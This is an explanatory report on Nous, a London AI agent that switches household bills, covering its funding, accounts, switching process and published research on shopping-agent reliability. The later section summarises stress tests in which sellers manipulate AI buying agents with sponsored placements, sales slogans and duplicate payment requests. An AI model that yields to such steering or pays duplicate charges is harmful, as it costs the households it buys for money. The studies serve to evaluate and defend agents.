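# Nous and its $17 million raise for a household AI agent

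## What is Nous, and what did it raise in October 2026?

Nous is a London company whose AI agent handles household bills and administration. It moves customers to cheaper energy, broadband, mobile and car insurance deals, cancels subscriptions, fills in forms and keeps the family calendar. The name rhymes with "house" and means common sense. On 26 October 2026 the company announced $17 million of new investment. It is a different company from Nous Research, the US maker of the Hermes agent.

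The venture capital firms Heartcore Capital and Mosaic Ventures provided the money, joined by Chalfen Ventures, Joyance Partners and Bain Future Back Ventures, according to *Nous raises $17M to expand its household AI agent beyond the UK* (Dina, 2026). Several angel investors also put in their own money. Dina names Tom Blomfield, who co-founded the bank Monzo and the payments company GoCardless, Brent Hoberman of Founders Factory, and Marc Warner, a co-founder of the AI company Faculty.

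Of these investors, Mosaic, Chalfen, Blomfield, Hoberman and Warner had already invested in Nous by the middle of 2023. Their return is a mildly good sign, since existing shareholders tend to see more of a start-up's numbers than outsiders do, but they also have an earlier stake to protect. Heartcore, the larger addition, was founded in 2007, invests in young European companies and manages more than €700 million, according to Heartcore Capital's *About us*.

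Nous plans to spend the money on expanding its service and entering other countries, though it has not said which ones it will enter first. Greg Marsh, the founder and chief executive, gave the most detail to Mike Butcher of the news site Pathfounders. Butcher (2026) reports in *As AI agents come for household spending decisions* that home insurance should come within months, and that Marsh also wants the agent to deal with savings accounts, interest rates and the consolidation of credit card debt. Tech.eu reports that Nous also plans more tools for everyday tasks.

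Nous has not published the valuation at which the investors bought in, so outsiders cannot tell what share of the company the $17 million bought. It has not published its revenue either, which makes it hard to judge how long the money will last. The figures it does publish cover use and savings, including a count of almost 250,000 UK households.

### Agents, comparison sites and switching services

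An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out tasks for a user as well as answering questions. Dhruv Batra, a co-founder of the US start-up Yutori, attributed the difference between a chatbot and an agent to "an external environment" in Verdict's *AI assistant startup Yutori raises $15m in seed funding*. An agent acts on something outside the conversation, such as a website or an account, and its mistakes have effects there too. For example, when a broadband contract is about to run out, a chatbot can explain how to look for a better one, while an agent can choose the new contract and order it. Nous is an agent by this definition because, Tech.eu reports, it makes decisions and carries them out once a household has authorised it.

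Households in Britain already had two ways to get a cheaper deal without ringing round suppliers. The more familiar is the price comparison site, which lists many suppliers' offers for the same thing. The visitor types in some details, reads the list, chooses and applies. The supplier usually pays the site a commission for bringing in the customer. Critics argue that this arrangement costs customers money. Malyon, who was launching an alternative called WattsWatt, complained to BusinessCloud that energy suppliers pay "extortionate fees" to appear in search results and then recover them through bills. Malyon had a rival product to promote, and so did Nous when it criticised the sites' commissions in 2023.

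Customers also have to remember to return to a comparison site. Many don't, and suppliers know it. Customers who stay put pay more than similar customers who switch or renegotiate, and the difference is called the loyalty penalty. Tech.eu's *Staring down the barrel of a loaded gun* (2022) put its cost to UK consumers at more than £4 billion a year.

Automatic switching services were created to deal with that forgetfulness. The customer signs up once, and the service then moves them to a new supplier whenever a better deal appears. Look After My Bills did this for energy. The start-up investor Y Combinator backed it in winter 2018, and it has since been acquired (Y Combinator, *Look After My Bills*). The idea predates current AI models and does not depend on them, because ordinary software can compare tariffs.

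The oldest part of Nous is an automatic switching service of this kind. The company has since added coverage of several types of bill, help with errands such as finding a plumber or booking an appointment, and an AI model that can read documents and handle tasks that have no fixed form.

### From a tariff dispute to an AI agent

Before Nous, Marsh worked in venture capital at Index Ventures and then co-founded onefinestay, a marketplace for renting expensive homes. The hotel group Accor bought it in 2016, for $200 million according to Butcher. In early 2020 Marsh found that British Gas had moved his household onto the wrong tariff, and he spent hours on hold trying to get it changed. Around the same time he caught Covid, and his wife went into labour while he was ill at home. In London TechWatch's *Nous Raises $9M for its Household Bill Monitoring Platform*, he says British Gas called while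 he was waiting for news from the hospital.

The details of the founder's story differ between tellings. In the London TechWatch interview, the wrong tariff alone had put him on course to overpay by thousands of pounds. In a company account from the following year, the thousands came from going through all the family's bills. The story has been polished for the press, and it matters little which version is right, but it explains why the company from the start targeted bills that people pay without looking at them.

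The company behind Nous dates from 1 March 2021. Its legal name, Eighteen And A Half Limited, presumably comes from its former registered office at 18 and a Half Sekforde Street in London. FinSMEs (2022) lists its leadership team: Marsh, Christian Hølmer as chief technology officer, Glen Walker as chief operating officer, Jon Rudoe as chief commercial officer and Lydia Howland as head of service development.

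In February 2022 Nous announced a seed round, a start-up's first substantial outside investment. The round, led by Mosaic, raised $9 million (£6.6 million) and included more than 65 angel investors, according to UKTN's *‘Google meets Which’* (2022). One of them was John Fingleton, a former head of the Office of Fair Trading, the consumer and competition regulator that preceded the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA).

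Those investors were mostly funding a plan. In early 2022, Nous offered a free report that identified a household's suppliers and forecast what it would spend with them. To get the report, a user gave an address and connected a bank account through open banking, the UK system for sharing bank data with other companies. The part that would act on the forecast was not yet available to the public. Marsh described it to Tech.eu as "an autopilot for household admin" and intended to charge a subscription for it.

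Later in 2022, when inflation was high, Nous launched a free personal cost-of-living forecast, announced in Ace Media's press release *Consumer champions Nous launch free personal cost-of-living forecast*. The tool worked out a family's current spending on energy, television, broadband, phones, fuel, mortgage, council tax, water and national insurance, then calculated how many pounds each coming price rise would add. Nous estimated that a family of four faced an extra £3,000 or more over twelve months. Households still had to act on the forecast themselves. Nous planned to launch its paid bill-management service the next year. At the time, it promised to take no commission when users switched, but it has since changed that position.

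Ace Media's *Cost-of-living start-up launches new AI assistant to make sense of household bills*, a Nous press release dated 20 July 2023, announced an AI assistant that read bills. Users could upload documents one at a time or connect an email inbox so that new bills went to Nous as they arrived. The assistant sorted and summarised each bill and flagged things like estimated meter readings and chances to save. It handled only energy bills at first, with broadband, mobile and insurance documents to follow. If it found a cheaper energy deal, users could have Nous switch them with "a couple of clicks".

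In that same release, Nous described its automated switching service as "now live" after more than a year in private beta (a trial with a limited group of users). But in October 2026 both Dina and Butcher reported that the product had left beta in 2025. Butcher dated this to early in the year, about eighteen months after Nous had called the service live in the summer of 2023. The 2023 release is also inconsistent, since its background notes say the company "launched in beta earlier this year". FinTech Global's *Nouse secures seed amid cost of living crisis* (2022) had already described the business as growing "out of closed beta" at the time of the seed round.

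Start-ups use the word "launch" loosely, and a company can open a service to customers while still considering it a trial. The choice of launch date affects how the growth looks. Nous measures its recent growth from early 2025, when it had already been switching people's energy for well over a year.

The word "agent" is also newer than the product. In an earlier job advert, Nous described itself as "an AI-powered assistant that helps households manage their bills". Its careers page uses "an intelligent agent" instead, and a newer advert, *Product Engineer*, opens with "an AI agent that takes some of the load of life". The change is partly fashion, but it also seems to reflect real additions, because the newer advert presents two products as just launched, one that finds and buys insurance for the user and another that cancels unwanted subscriptions.

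Marsh told Tech.eu in October 2026 that Nous had spent the previous 18 months building and refining the agent. That work would have started around April 2025, just after the reported exit from beta. Most likely, a bill-switching service left beta in early 2025, and Nous then built much of what it now sells as an agent on top of it.

### Earlier money and the company's accounts

Butcher puts the total that Nous has raised at $27 million, including the new $17 million and about $10 million raised earlier. The original seed announcement gave $9 million, but Nous's July 2023 release gave $10 million and named Chalfen as a participant alongside Mosaic. Nous may therefore have raised a little more after February 2022, or the $10 million may be rounded.

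UK companies must file accounts and notices of share issues with Companies House, the public register. Endole, a business-data firm, republishes much of this information. Endole's *Nous* confirms that Eighteen And A Half Limited operates the service. The figures below come from Endole's *Eighteen And A Half Limited*, and those for 2022 are calculated from the yearly changes given there.

| | End of 2022 | End of 2023 |
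|---|---|---|
| Cash in bank | £3.52 million | £0.90 million |
| Total assets | £5.77 million | £3.46 million |
| Liabilities | £0.06 million | £0.10 million |
| Net assets | £5.72 million | £3.36 million |
| Employees | 14 | 21 |

The fall in cash probably overstates the trouble, because Nous held another £2.5 million or so in other assets at the end of 2023, which Endole does not break down. Net assets are the better guide. They fell by £2.36 million over the year, which is roughly how much more the company spent than it earned, provided that it sold no new shares. At the same pace, the remaining £3.36 million would have lasted about 17 months, to around May 2025. It might not have lasted that long, because the workforce had just grown by half. Revenue growth could have offset this, but Nous left turnover out of its public accounts, as small companies are allowed to do. The figures are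 also old. Endole's summary dates from September 2025, when the accounts for 2024 were still due.

On these figures, Nous needed new money well before October 2026, and the filings suggest that it got some. The company issued new shares on 1 July 2024 and 10 April 2025, and Maximilian Niederhofer became a director on 10 January 2025. He is a general partner of Heartcore and had earlier invested in onefinestay, according to Skift's conference biography, *Max Niederhofer*. He very probably sits on the board for Heartcore, since venture capital firms commonly take a board seat when they invest and Heartcore headed the list of backers in 2026. However, Endole's entry for the appointment does not mention a fund, and he may hold the seat personally, given his history with Marsh.

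If so, Heartcore's involvement began about 21 months before the announcement. The April 2025 share issue looks like more than a minor event such as staff exercising options. Nous filed new articles of association, its internal rulebook, in the same week of May as the notice of the new shares, and investors often ask for changes to the articles when they invest.

No funding round became public in this period. In August 2026, Tech.eu's deal database still listed only the 2022 seed round, but the same entry describes Nous as a designer of virtual trading platforms, so it deserves little weight. Butcher's count doesn't include a separate round either. That leaves two explanations: Heartcore or others may have invested money in 2024 and 2025 that nobody has added to the $27 million, or the $17 million may already include that money. Start-ups often announce money they received in stages as a single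 sum.

If the second explanation is right, Nous had already spent some of the $17 million before announcing it, and has less left for new products and new countries. Endole lists the dates of the share issues but not the sums, so its records don't show whether this happened. Companies House forms for new shares normally state the number issued and the price paid for each, so the two notices that Nous filed in May 2025 should show how much money had come in by then.

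## How does the agent switch a supplier or handle a household task?

Nous needs to know what a household already pays before it can look for anything cheaper, so a new member starts by handing over paperwork. The company has not published a full technical account of what happens next, but it explained the service to customers on a help page in April 2025 and described how it works in some detail in job adverts for engineers and operations staff from 2025 and 2026. Some of the projects in the adverts are things a new hire might build, which suggests that Nous did not have them yet.

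### From a pile of bills to a recommendation

A household that pays £46 a month for broadband on a contract ending on 31 January, for example, can upload its bills or connect an email inbox. Nous can also look at bank data, and its *Product Engineer* advert describes using open banking to find and cancel unwanted subscriptions. In *Nous co*, a 2023 thread on the MoneySavingExpert forum, a contributor wrote that the company's privacy statement asked for access to emails from utilities and to bank transactions, and was not willing to grant it. That account is second-hand and three years old, but it fits the features Nous now offers.

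A household probably doesn't have to give Nous access to all of this to get one cheaper deal, since users could upload documents instead of connecting an inbox when the feature launched. A bank feed shows whom the household pays and how much, but not its broadband speed or contract end date, so Nous needs documents for those.

Next, the agent has to turn the documents into data. In an advert from February 2026, Nous outlined a process that takes "a messy bundle of bills", sorts them by type, extracts the key terms and recommends a better arrangement. This involves recognising that one file is a broadband bill and another a council tax notice, then copying details such as the supplier, price, speed and end date into separate database fields. Nous describes its extraction as "multimodal", meaning the AI model handles images as well as text, so a photograph of a paper bill should work.

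The end date is the most useful of those fields and often the hardest to find, because an ordinary monthly bill may omit it. It appears in the original contract and in the notice that Ofcom, the communications regulator, requires broadband and mobile providers to send 10 to 40 days before a contract ends. Nous wrote in *Staff Product Engineer*, a job advert from early 2026, that better document reading may involve helping users find the right document. It also wanted to halve the journey from uploading bills to seeing an accurate recommendation.

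Once the database holds the right date, an ordinary program can check it against today's date every morning, without AI. For a fixed energy tariff, the date to watch is 49 days before the tariff ends, because suppliers can't charge an exit fee to customers who leave from then on.

When a contract nears its end, Nous looks for what Nous called "like-for-like alternatives" on the April 2025 help page, from providers that suit the household and meet the company's standards for value and quality. It has not published the formula. For the household above, suppose the current speed is 150 megabits a second and the market offers these three deals:

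- £24 a month for 36 megabits
- £29 a month for 150 megabits
- £33 a month for 500 megabits

Under a like-for-like rule, the agent picks the £29 deal and saves £17 a month, even though the slower line costs less. But contracts differ in more than speed, so Nous has to decide whether a 24-month contract with a price rise each spring counts as "like" a 12-month contract without one. Customers can't see how it has made these decisions. Nous also had access to some tariffs that weren't available elsewhere, which makes its choices harder to check against a comparison site.

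The best deal may come from the household's current supplier. In a November 2024 letter to Ofgem, the energy regulator, Nous (2024) said it found deals with "new and existing suppliers", monitored their service quality and switched people according to their preferences. At the time, a rule stopped energy suppliers from reserving their cheapest tariffs for new customers. Nous put the typical saving in October 2024 at £86 a year, or 5% below the price cap, whether a customer switched supplier or took a new deal with the same one.

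Many people would rather stay with their supplier when the saving is that size. Nous surveyed 818 energy customers, about half of whom had changed supplier or tariff in the previous two years. Of those who had, 18% would change supplier for a saving below £99, while 40% would accept a new deal from their current supplier. Nous was using the survey to argue for abolishing the rule, so it had a reason to stress the result, but the preference is plausible. An agent that follows its users' wishes will sometimes change the tariff and keep the supplier.

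### What the household authorises

In April 2025, Nous by default tracked members' contracts, proposed cheaper ones and carried out the switch. Members who selected "Manual mode" still got the reminder and the proposal but had to make the switch themselves. On the free tier, Nous managed up to two services, so a household that wanted help with energy, broadband and mobile had to pay or handle one of the three itself. These terms may have changed since then, and the range of services has changed. The help page covered mortgages, which are missing from the October 2026 descriptions, and listed home and car insurance as coming "soon", but only car insurance had arrived by October 2026.

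It was unclear from the help page whether members had to approve each proposed deal or Nous would go ahead unless they objected. In the summer of 2023 a switch took a couple of clicks, which sounds as if members had to approve it. By November 2024 Nous was telling Ofgem that it switched people "pro-actively". Dina reports that the agent makes decisions for households once they sign up, while Tech.eu's *Nous lands $17M to bring AI-powered household management to more homes* (2026) reports that it acts once the user has authorised it. Neither article explains whether one authorisation covers every later switch.

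If Nous treats silence as consent, a member who misses messages during a two-week holiday could come home to a two-year broadband contract. Nous most likely gets standing permission to search for deals and prepare switches, then asks the member to approve each new contract, though this is an inference from how such services usually work. Separate approval seems almost unavoidable for car insurance, because the customer has to confirm that the answers about drivers, mileage and past claims are correct.

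### A car insurance renewal, step by step

Nous uses large language models for most tasks and fixed rules for sensitive ones such as money decisions. A language model can interpret a letter in an unfamiliar layout, or a reply like "same as last year but my son's moved out". But it can also misread a date, and the wrong date looks as certain as the right one. Fixed rules can't read the letter, but they process a given date the same way every time. Marsh told Butcher that in managing bills or broking insurance, "being usually right or being probably correct isn't good enough". When the automated process fails, a staff member is supposed to spot the problem and fix it.

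ClearScore, a UK credit-checking company, has published more about how it divides the work in a similar product. According to The Paypers' *ClearScore brings credit broking to Caisey AI*, its AI assistant runs the conversation with someone applying for a credit card, while the lender's own systems make the credit decision. The AI can't move the application to its next stage until the application meets the regulatory conditions for that stage. Each conversation leaves a record of the customer's information, the disclosures and the consents, which ClearScore can replay later. The product was still in testing in December 2026.

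Nous has not published its checkpoints. The table shows how the work could be divided for a car policy that ends on 20 January, with an invented renewal price of £612 and an excess of £250 (the part of any claim the driver pays).

| Step | Language model | Fixed rules | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the renewal letter | Finds the end date, price, excess, car and drivers | Reject impossible dates and malformed registration numbers | Staff look at letters that fail the checks |
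| Fill the gaps | Asks about mileage, jobs and recent claims, and interprets the replies | Block progress until every required question has an answer | The customer confirms each answer |
| Compare quotes | Explains the differences in plain words | Drop quotes with weaker cover or a higher excess, then sort by price | The customer accepts or declines |
| Buy the new policy | No part | Pay exactly the quoted price and start cover when the old policy ends | The customer approves the payment |
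| Stop the old renewal | Writes to the old insurer and reads the reply | Keep the case open until confirmation arrives | Staff ring the insurer if none comes |

Suppose the driver gets two quotes, £505 with an excess of £600 and £540 with an excess of £250. The rule discards the cheaper quote because it would leave the driver £350 worse off after an accident. The £540 quote still saves £72. A language model could probably reach the same answer, but Nous could not promise that it would for every customer, or easily show afterwards why it chose that quote.

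Most of the risk lies in the customer's answers. In *DRN-4818484*, a complaint published by the Financial Ombudsman Service, a driver had bought a policy through a price comparison site. The insurer later decided he had answered the question about his no-claims discount incorrectly, and asked him for more money. An agent could cause the same problem by copying the number of claim-free years from an old letter without checking whether the driver had claimed since.

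Old documents can also be wrong from the start. In *DRN-4369276*, another complaint to the Ombudsman, a couple had told First Central that their previous car was a write-off and they wanted to insure a different one. First Central didn't update the policy, which renewed in September 2022 with the wrong car on it. A model could read that renewal letter correctly and still insure the wrong vehicle. The remedy is a fixed rule that compares the registration number in the letter with the one the household has given, and stops the agent if they differ. Neither complaint was caused by an AI agent's mistake, so the old ways of buying cover don't guarantee accuracy either.

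Nous claims to handle the whole search and purchase for car insurance, while other services only pass on a link to the best deal. It has not explained where it gets the quotes. Getting them may soon become easier. *Compare the Market launches AI agentic finance protocol* (McGee, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 the price comparison site announced an open protocol, a shared set of technical rules, for AI agents that help people shop for financial products. If insurers adopt it, an agent could exchange exact data fields with them and would have less need to interpret web pages.

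### How a switch works in the UK

Energy, broadband and mobile companies already have standard procedures for moving a customer between suppliers. These procedures handle much of the switch, and an agent only has to start them correctly and supply what they require. Car insurance has no equivalent procedure for changing insurers.

| Service | Who ends the old contract | Usual time | Cooling-off period |
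|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | The new supplier | Up to 5 working days, or a later date the customer picks | 14 days |
| Broadband | The new provider | From one working day, longer if an engineer has to visit | 14 days |
| Mobile | The new provider, with a code from the customer | One working day | 14 days |
| Car insurance | The customer or an agent | New cover can start the same day | 14 days, less a charge for cover already provided |

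A cooling-off period is the time in which a customer can cancel a new contract without giving a reason. It lasts 14 days for contracts that people make online or by phone, including anything they buy through Nous.

**Energy.** The household, or an intermediary acting for it, applies to the new supplier, which arranges the transfer with the old one. Ofgem's *Switch energy supplier* gives a limit of five working days. Santander's *You’ve got the power* (2026), a guide to the bank's own switching partner, gives the same figure and adds that the supply continues throughout. The gas and electricity arrive through the same pipes and wires. The old supplier needs a meter reading from around the day of the switch to work out the final bill, and for a home without a smart meter that means asking the household. The switch can finish well before the 14-day cooling-off period ends, and a household that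 changes its mind after the switch has to arrange another one.

Until September 2024, many people who changed broadband provider had to contact both companies and coordinate the dates themselves. Ofcom introduced One Touch Switch that month, so customers no longer have to contact their old provider. The customer gives the new provider their name, address and current provider's name. The two companies match the records electronically, and the old provider sends the customer details of any early exit charge and how the switch would affect other services, such as a television package. If the customer still wants to switch, the new provider does the rest.

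For the household whose contract ends on 31 January, Nous would place an order with the £29 provider and schedule the switch for that day or just after. The customer receives the notice about exit charges, which needs checking before the order goes through. Nous would see it only if the customer has connected an inbox or forwards it. A sensible fixed rule would stop any switch where the exit charge exceeds the saving.

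A mobile customer who wants to keep their number when switching networks texts "PAC" to 65075. The current network replies within a minute with a code, which lasts 30 days, and any charge for leaving early. The customer gives the code to the new network, which moves the number within one working day. The move also ends the old contract. Customers can also get a code by phone or through their online account. The text has to come from the phone being switched, which Nous does not control, so the simplest solution is for the agent to ask the member to send the text and pass on the code.

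Nous gave an example of this sort of exchange in an early 2026 advert for a senior engineer. The agent asks for missing information on WhatsApp, the member replies there, and the software "pick[s] up cleanly" where it had stopped. A switch can wait days for such a reply. Nous runs these long processes on Temporal, a program that records each completed step so that a job can resume after a delay or a crash. The new engineer might have to set the time limits, decide what happens when something goes wrong, and get the other teams to use the same pattern. This implies that Nous did not yet have a single way of handling such replies across its services, although it was already switching people. According to Nous' *Product Manager*, the company was also looking in mid-2026 for a first product manager for the underlying shared software, which the chief technology officer had been running alongside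 other duties.

Suppliers' computer systems also cause difficulties. The February 2026 advert mentions "flaky responses" from a major provider's API, the channel through which one company's software sends requests to another's. If Nous sends an order and gets no reply, the order may have failed, or it may have gone through and only the reply was lost. Sending it again could leave the household with two contracts. The usual precaution is to attach the same reference number to every attempt, so that the supplier can recognise a duplicate, or to look up the order before resending it. These are conventional software problems that a better language model would do little to solve.

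Most annual car insurance policies renew automatically unless the customer stops them, and the new insurer won't do this for the customer. Nous should therefore buy the new policy first, timed to start when the old one ends, and then tell the old insurer not to renew. If it stopped the renewal first and the purchase then failed, the car would be left uninsured, and driving it would be an offence. If Nous buys the new policy but its message to the old insurer doesn't arrive, the household pays for two policies until somebody notices. This is easier to fix, because the customer can cancel the unwanted renewal during the cooling-off period.

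### Subscriptions and plumbers

There is no shared system for cancelling subscriptions, as there is for changing energy supplier. Some companies have a button on their website, some require an email, and others make customers ring during office hours. Nous can find subscriptions through open banking, because ordinary software can easily spot a payment of the same amount to the same company every month. But bank data doesn't show whether anyone still watches a streaming service, so the agent has to ask whether the household wants to keep it.

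Cancelling a direct debit stops the payment but doesn't end the contract, so a gym may still be owed the rest of the year's fees and can chase the customer for them. A cancellation has to reach the company in a form it accepts, and Nous needs some evidence that it arrived. Nous has not published how it delivers these requests or how often its staff have to step in. A language model is suited to handling the varied websites and awkward replies. A fixed rule can then check whether the payment appears again the next month, which would mean the cancellation failed.

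Booking a plumber has even less structure. The agent has to find firms nearby, describe the leak, ask about price and availability, compare answers that may arrive by text, email or phone, and fit a visit into the family calendar. Tradespeople have no common price list, and quotes are hard to compare when one plumber charges by the hour and another for the whole job. The agent can still apply simple rules, such as refusing a slot that clashes with the school run or asking for approval above a spending limit, but these don't help it judge whether the plumber is any good. If the repair fails, the household doesn't get its money back by switching to another plumber. Nous lists finding tradespeople and booking appointments among the agent's abilities, but it has published much less about them than about switching, and nothing on whether the agent can make phone calls.

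### More work for the same staff

People have been part of the service throughout. In a July 2023 consumer press release, *NEW AI TOOL HELPS HOUSEHOLDS SAVE £1,000 ON BILLS*, Nous promised that AI and "real-life experts" would check bills and move people to better deals. By June 2025 the company had a Managed Service Operations team and wanted someone to help it grow without "throwing humans at the problem". A November 2025 advert described staff managing inboxes and tickets in a "human-plus-tech model". One project in the February 2026 advert was to reduce a ten-step staff process to two clicks. In the summer of 2026, Nous was still advertising for someone to move work "out of inboxes and manual processes", in a post titled *Operations & Automation Associate*.

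Marsh told Butcher in October 2026 that the volume of work had risen twentyfold in a year while the operations and customer service team stayed the same size. He also said that software now handles the vast majority of interactions with users. If both statements are right, the average case takes a twentieth of the staff time it took a year ago. For example, a team that used to step in on one case in five could now handle only one in a hundred, if each still takes as long.

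Better automation is the obvious explanation, and the adverts show that Nous was working hard on it. But Marsh did not define "volume", and the mix of work may also have changed. A free member who uploads one bill and then waits a year for a reminder adds to the count but needs hardly any help. No one can separate the two effects unless Nous publishes the share of switches that staff have to fix.

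Nous wrote on its careers page in July 2026 that its work would have been impossible even two years earlier because the models weren't good enough. Marsh had been more confident in July 2023, when he described generative AI as "perfectly suited" to catching nasty surprises in bills. The two statements are compatible if he meant only reading a bill, since acting on a bill requires a model to get many steps right in a row.

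The models have also become much cheaper. Butcher reports that Nous is moving more of its work from frontier models, the most capable on the market, to cheaper open-weight models. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so Nous could run it on its own machines or rent it from whichever host charges least. Reading energy bills is a good candidate for a cheaper model because the task is narrow and repeats thousands of times, and Nous can test the model on old bills whose correct answers it already knows.

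Falling prices would help explain how Nous can afford so much more work. For example, if its AI cost per task fell to a tenth while its volume grew twentyfold, its total AI bill would only double. But Nous has not published its costs, and the agent may now take many more steps for each customer than it did a year ago. Nous also gets the lower price only when it changes models, and it has to test each replacement first.

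When a case goes wrong, staff time probably costs Nous more than the models do. Ten minutes of an employee's time at £15 an hour costs £2.50. If a cheaper model saved a penny on each bill it read, Nous would need the savings from 250 bills to pay for one ten-minute correction. A cheaper model that misreads a few more end dates could therefore cost Nous more than it saves.

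## How reliable are AI agents that buy things for people?

Marsh told Tech.eu that people who let an agent spend their money need to know it's "up to the job", but Nous has not published an error rate. He told Butcher that the agent has to work "basically every time", but did not say how many switches had gone wrong. On its help page, Nous promised only "best efforts" to recommend suppliers that meet its standards.

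Some failures are obvious, such as an order that a supplier rejects. Staff deal with those, so Nous probably knows how many there are. Failures that look like successes are harder to count. If the agent ordered a slower broadband line than the household had, every system would record a completed switch, and Nous would find the mistake only if the customer complained or someone rechecked the case.

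Researchers have tested the kinds of AI model that Nous could use, mostly in simulated shops, but they have not tested Nous itself. Nous's narrow range of tasks, fixed rules and staff should make it more reliable than the same model working alone, but real household paperwork is messier than a simulated shop. The experiments can show which mistakes these models make and which checks help, but not how often Nous makes mistakes.

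### Paying the right amount once

The best current models rarely make mistakes with payments. *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) gave 12 models the same 80 tasks. In each task, an agent with a budget and a digital currency wallet had to buy financial data from simulated sellers, work out an answer and file an expense report. Software compared every payment with the seller's quote and the data delivered. The main difficulty in 26 tasks was a trap, such as a seller that charged more than its listed price or asked for payment twice.

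| Model | Tasks passed, out of 80 | Trap tasks passed, out of 26 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 79 | 26 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 25 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 79 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 60 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 58 | 7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 56 | 12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 36 | 2 |

The top three models made no payment or budget errors. But 80 tasks are too few to prove that a model is nearly perfect, since a score of 79 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 93% to almost 100%. Each model also tried each task only once. BlockRun, the company behind the benchmark, runs the gateway that connected the models, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

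The lower half of the table matters more to Nous because the company is moving work to cheaper open-weight models. GLM, Kimi and DeepSeek, whose Chinese developers usually publish their models' weights, failed between a quarter and two-fifths of the tasks. *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026) reports a separate test in which eight agents had 100 trials each and filled a shopping basket exactly right in only 30% to 57% of them. These scores don't rule out cheaper models for reading energy bills, but they are a reason not to let one handle payments without checks.

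Many of the payment failures were simple. When a seller asked for a second payment for data the agent had already bought, the agents paid again in 52 of 108 cases. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine such requests, while the cheaper Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine. An ordinary program that compares each charge with past receipts would have stopped all of these payments, whichever model was running. Nous needs the same protection against duplicate orders when a supplier's system fails to respond.

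### Choosing the right deal

Agents do much worse when a shop steers them toward products other than the best match. In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) built nine simulated marketplaces and 52 tasks, each with about 70 products and exactly one that best met the customer's request. They ran every task in two versions of the shop, with the same products and prices. One version presented the products neutrally, and the other used common sales techniques, including sponsored placements, countdowns and extra costs that appeared late.

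Models from five families bought the best product in 78.6% of attempts in the neutral shops and 17.3% in the others. The strongest in the main test, GPT-5.6 Sol on a low reasoning setting, fell from 91.0% to 53.8%. A high reasoning setting raised the same model's score from 51.7% to 90.0% in the 20 general retail tasks, even with all the sales techniques switched on. OpenAI has since released the GPT-6 models, which probably do better.

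But reasoning didn't help when the list was long. With 2,112 products on 88 pages of results, GPT-5.6 Sol on the high setting found the best one in 90% of attempts in the neutral shop. It found the best one in none of 50 attempts in the other shop, where it stopped on the first page every time and bought something acceptable.

Li and colleagues then gave the agent a structured checking process. It had to write down the customer's request before browsing, and it could call a tool before buying to check whether it had searched widely enough and settled the facts. This raised its success on the long lists from zero to 80%. With similar advice in its instructions but no tool, it succeeded 13% of the time. The test was small, with three attempts at each of five tasks, but the large gap suggests that building a check into the process works better than telling the model to be careful.

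These shops used all eight sales techniques at once, so the 17.3% is a stress-test result and doesn't predict how agents would do in ordinary shopping. But sponsored placement caused most of the drop in success. On its own, it cut GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate in the general shop from 100% to 63.3%.

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues had found the same weakness in simpler tests on older models. They showed Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash a page with eight products in two rows of four, and varied the products' positions, prices, ratings and labels across 500 layouts for each type of product. Moving a product from the bottom row to the top multiplied its odds of being chosen by about 3.4 with Claude and 1.4 with Gemini. In another test, when one of several otherwise identical items was slightly cheaper than the rest, GPT-4.1 failed to choose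 it about 9% of the time.

Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to pick products from the bottom row before an update and from the top row after it, so a company that changes models can also change what its customers buy. The position effects remained when the agent received a plain data list instead of a web page, so the new shared protocols for financial shopping will not automatically remove them.

More capable models have largely stopped choosing by position alone, at least from short lists. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) gave 28 models 3,600 hotel choices with two or three options each, built from 179 real New York hotels. Five small models picked the first option 88% to 100% of the time. The other 23 compared the hotels, but their choices differed widely. On the same two-option tasks, GPT-5.4 chose rooms averaging $247 a night and Phi-4 Mini chose rooms averaging $393. Neither is wrong if the customer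 stated no preference, but a household that asked for the cheapest suitable deal would want a fixed rule to make the choice.

Sales wording can also affect the choice. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) asked older models such as GPT-4o to choose between two equivalent products, one with an added sentence such as "Recommended by audio experts". They then raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. Among sentences that almost always won at equal prices, the increase needed ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. If the strongest effect carried over to broadband, a model would choose a £35 deal with the right sentence about as often as an equivalent £29 deal without it.

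Nous can avoid most of these errors if the model only extracts the facts and a rule then sorts every available deal. Slogans don't affect a sort by price, and the sort includes deals beyond the first page of results. This works for energy and broadband, where Nous can define a suitable deal in numbers. It works less well for plumbers, because the agent has to interpret descriptions and reviews that tradespeople have an incentive to make flattering. Commission is a separate problem because it could bias the rule itself.

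Agents also tend to accept the first offer they get. Every model showed this bias in *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a Microsoft simulation in which agents bought services from businesses. GPT-4.1 showed it least but still took the first proposal 60% of the time in one scenario, while GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took it every time in certain conditions. Newer models haggle more, but their results are not much better. In Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench* (May 2026), four models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 negotiated a price with a seller. They closed nearly every deal, usually close to the worst price the buyer could accept. Published energy tariffs aren't negotiable, so this weakness matters to Nous mainly if the agent bargains with an existing supplier or a tradesperson.

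### Misreadings and unfinished jobs

A model can find the best deal and then reject it after misreading a fact. Li and colleagues identified 23 such cases, and in most of them the model confused the list price with the price the customer would pay. A broadband bill could cause the same mistake because it shows an introductory price, a full price and a setup fee on one page.

Accuracy can also drop sharply on unfamiliar material. *Can We Trust AI Agents in the Supermarket?* (2026) tested whether two browser agents could judge sugar content from pictures of products. Each was right in 40 of 45 trials across Australia, the United States and Kazakhstan. In Sweden they scored 57% and 62%, close to guessing. The samples were small, but the results show why Nous would need to measure how accurately it reads documents separately for each supplier's layout, because a good average could hide one supplier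 whose bills the model often gets wrong.

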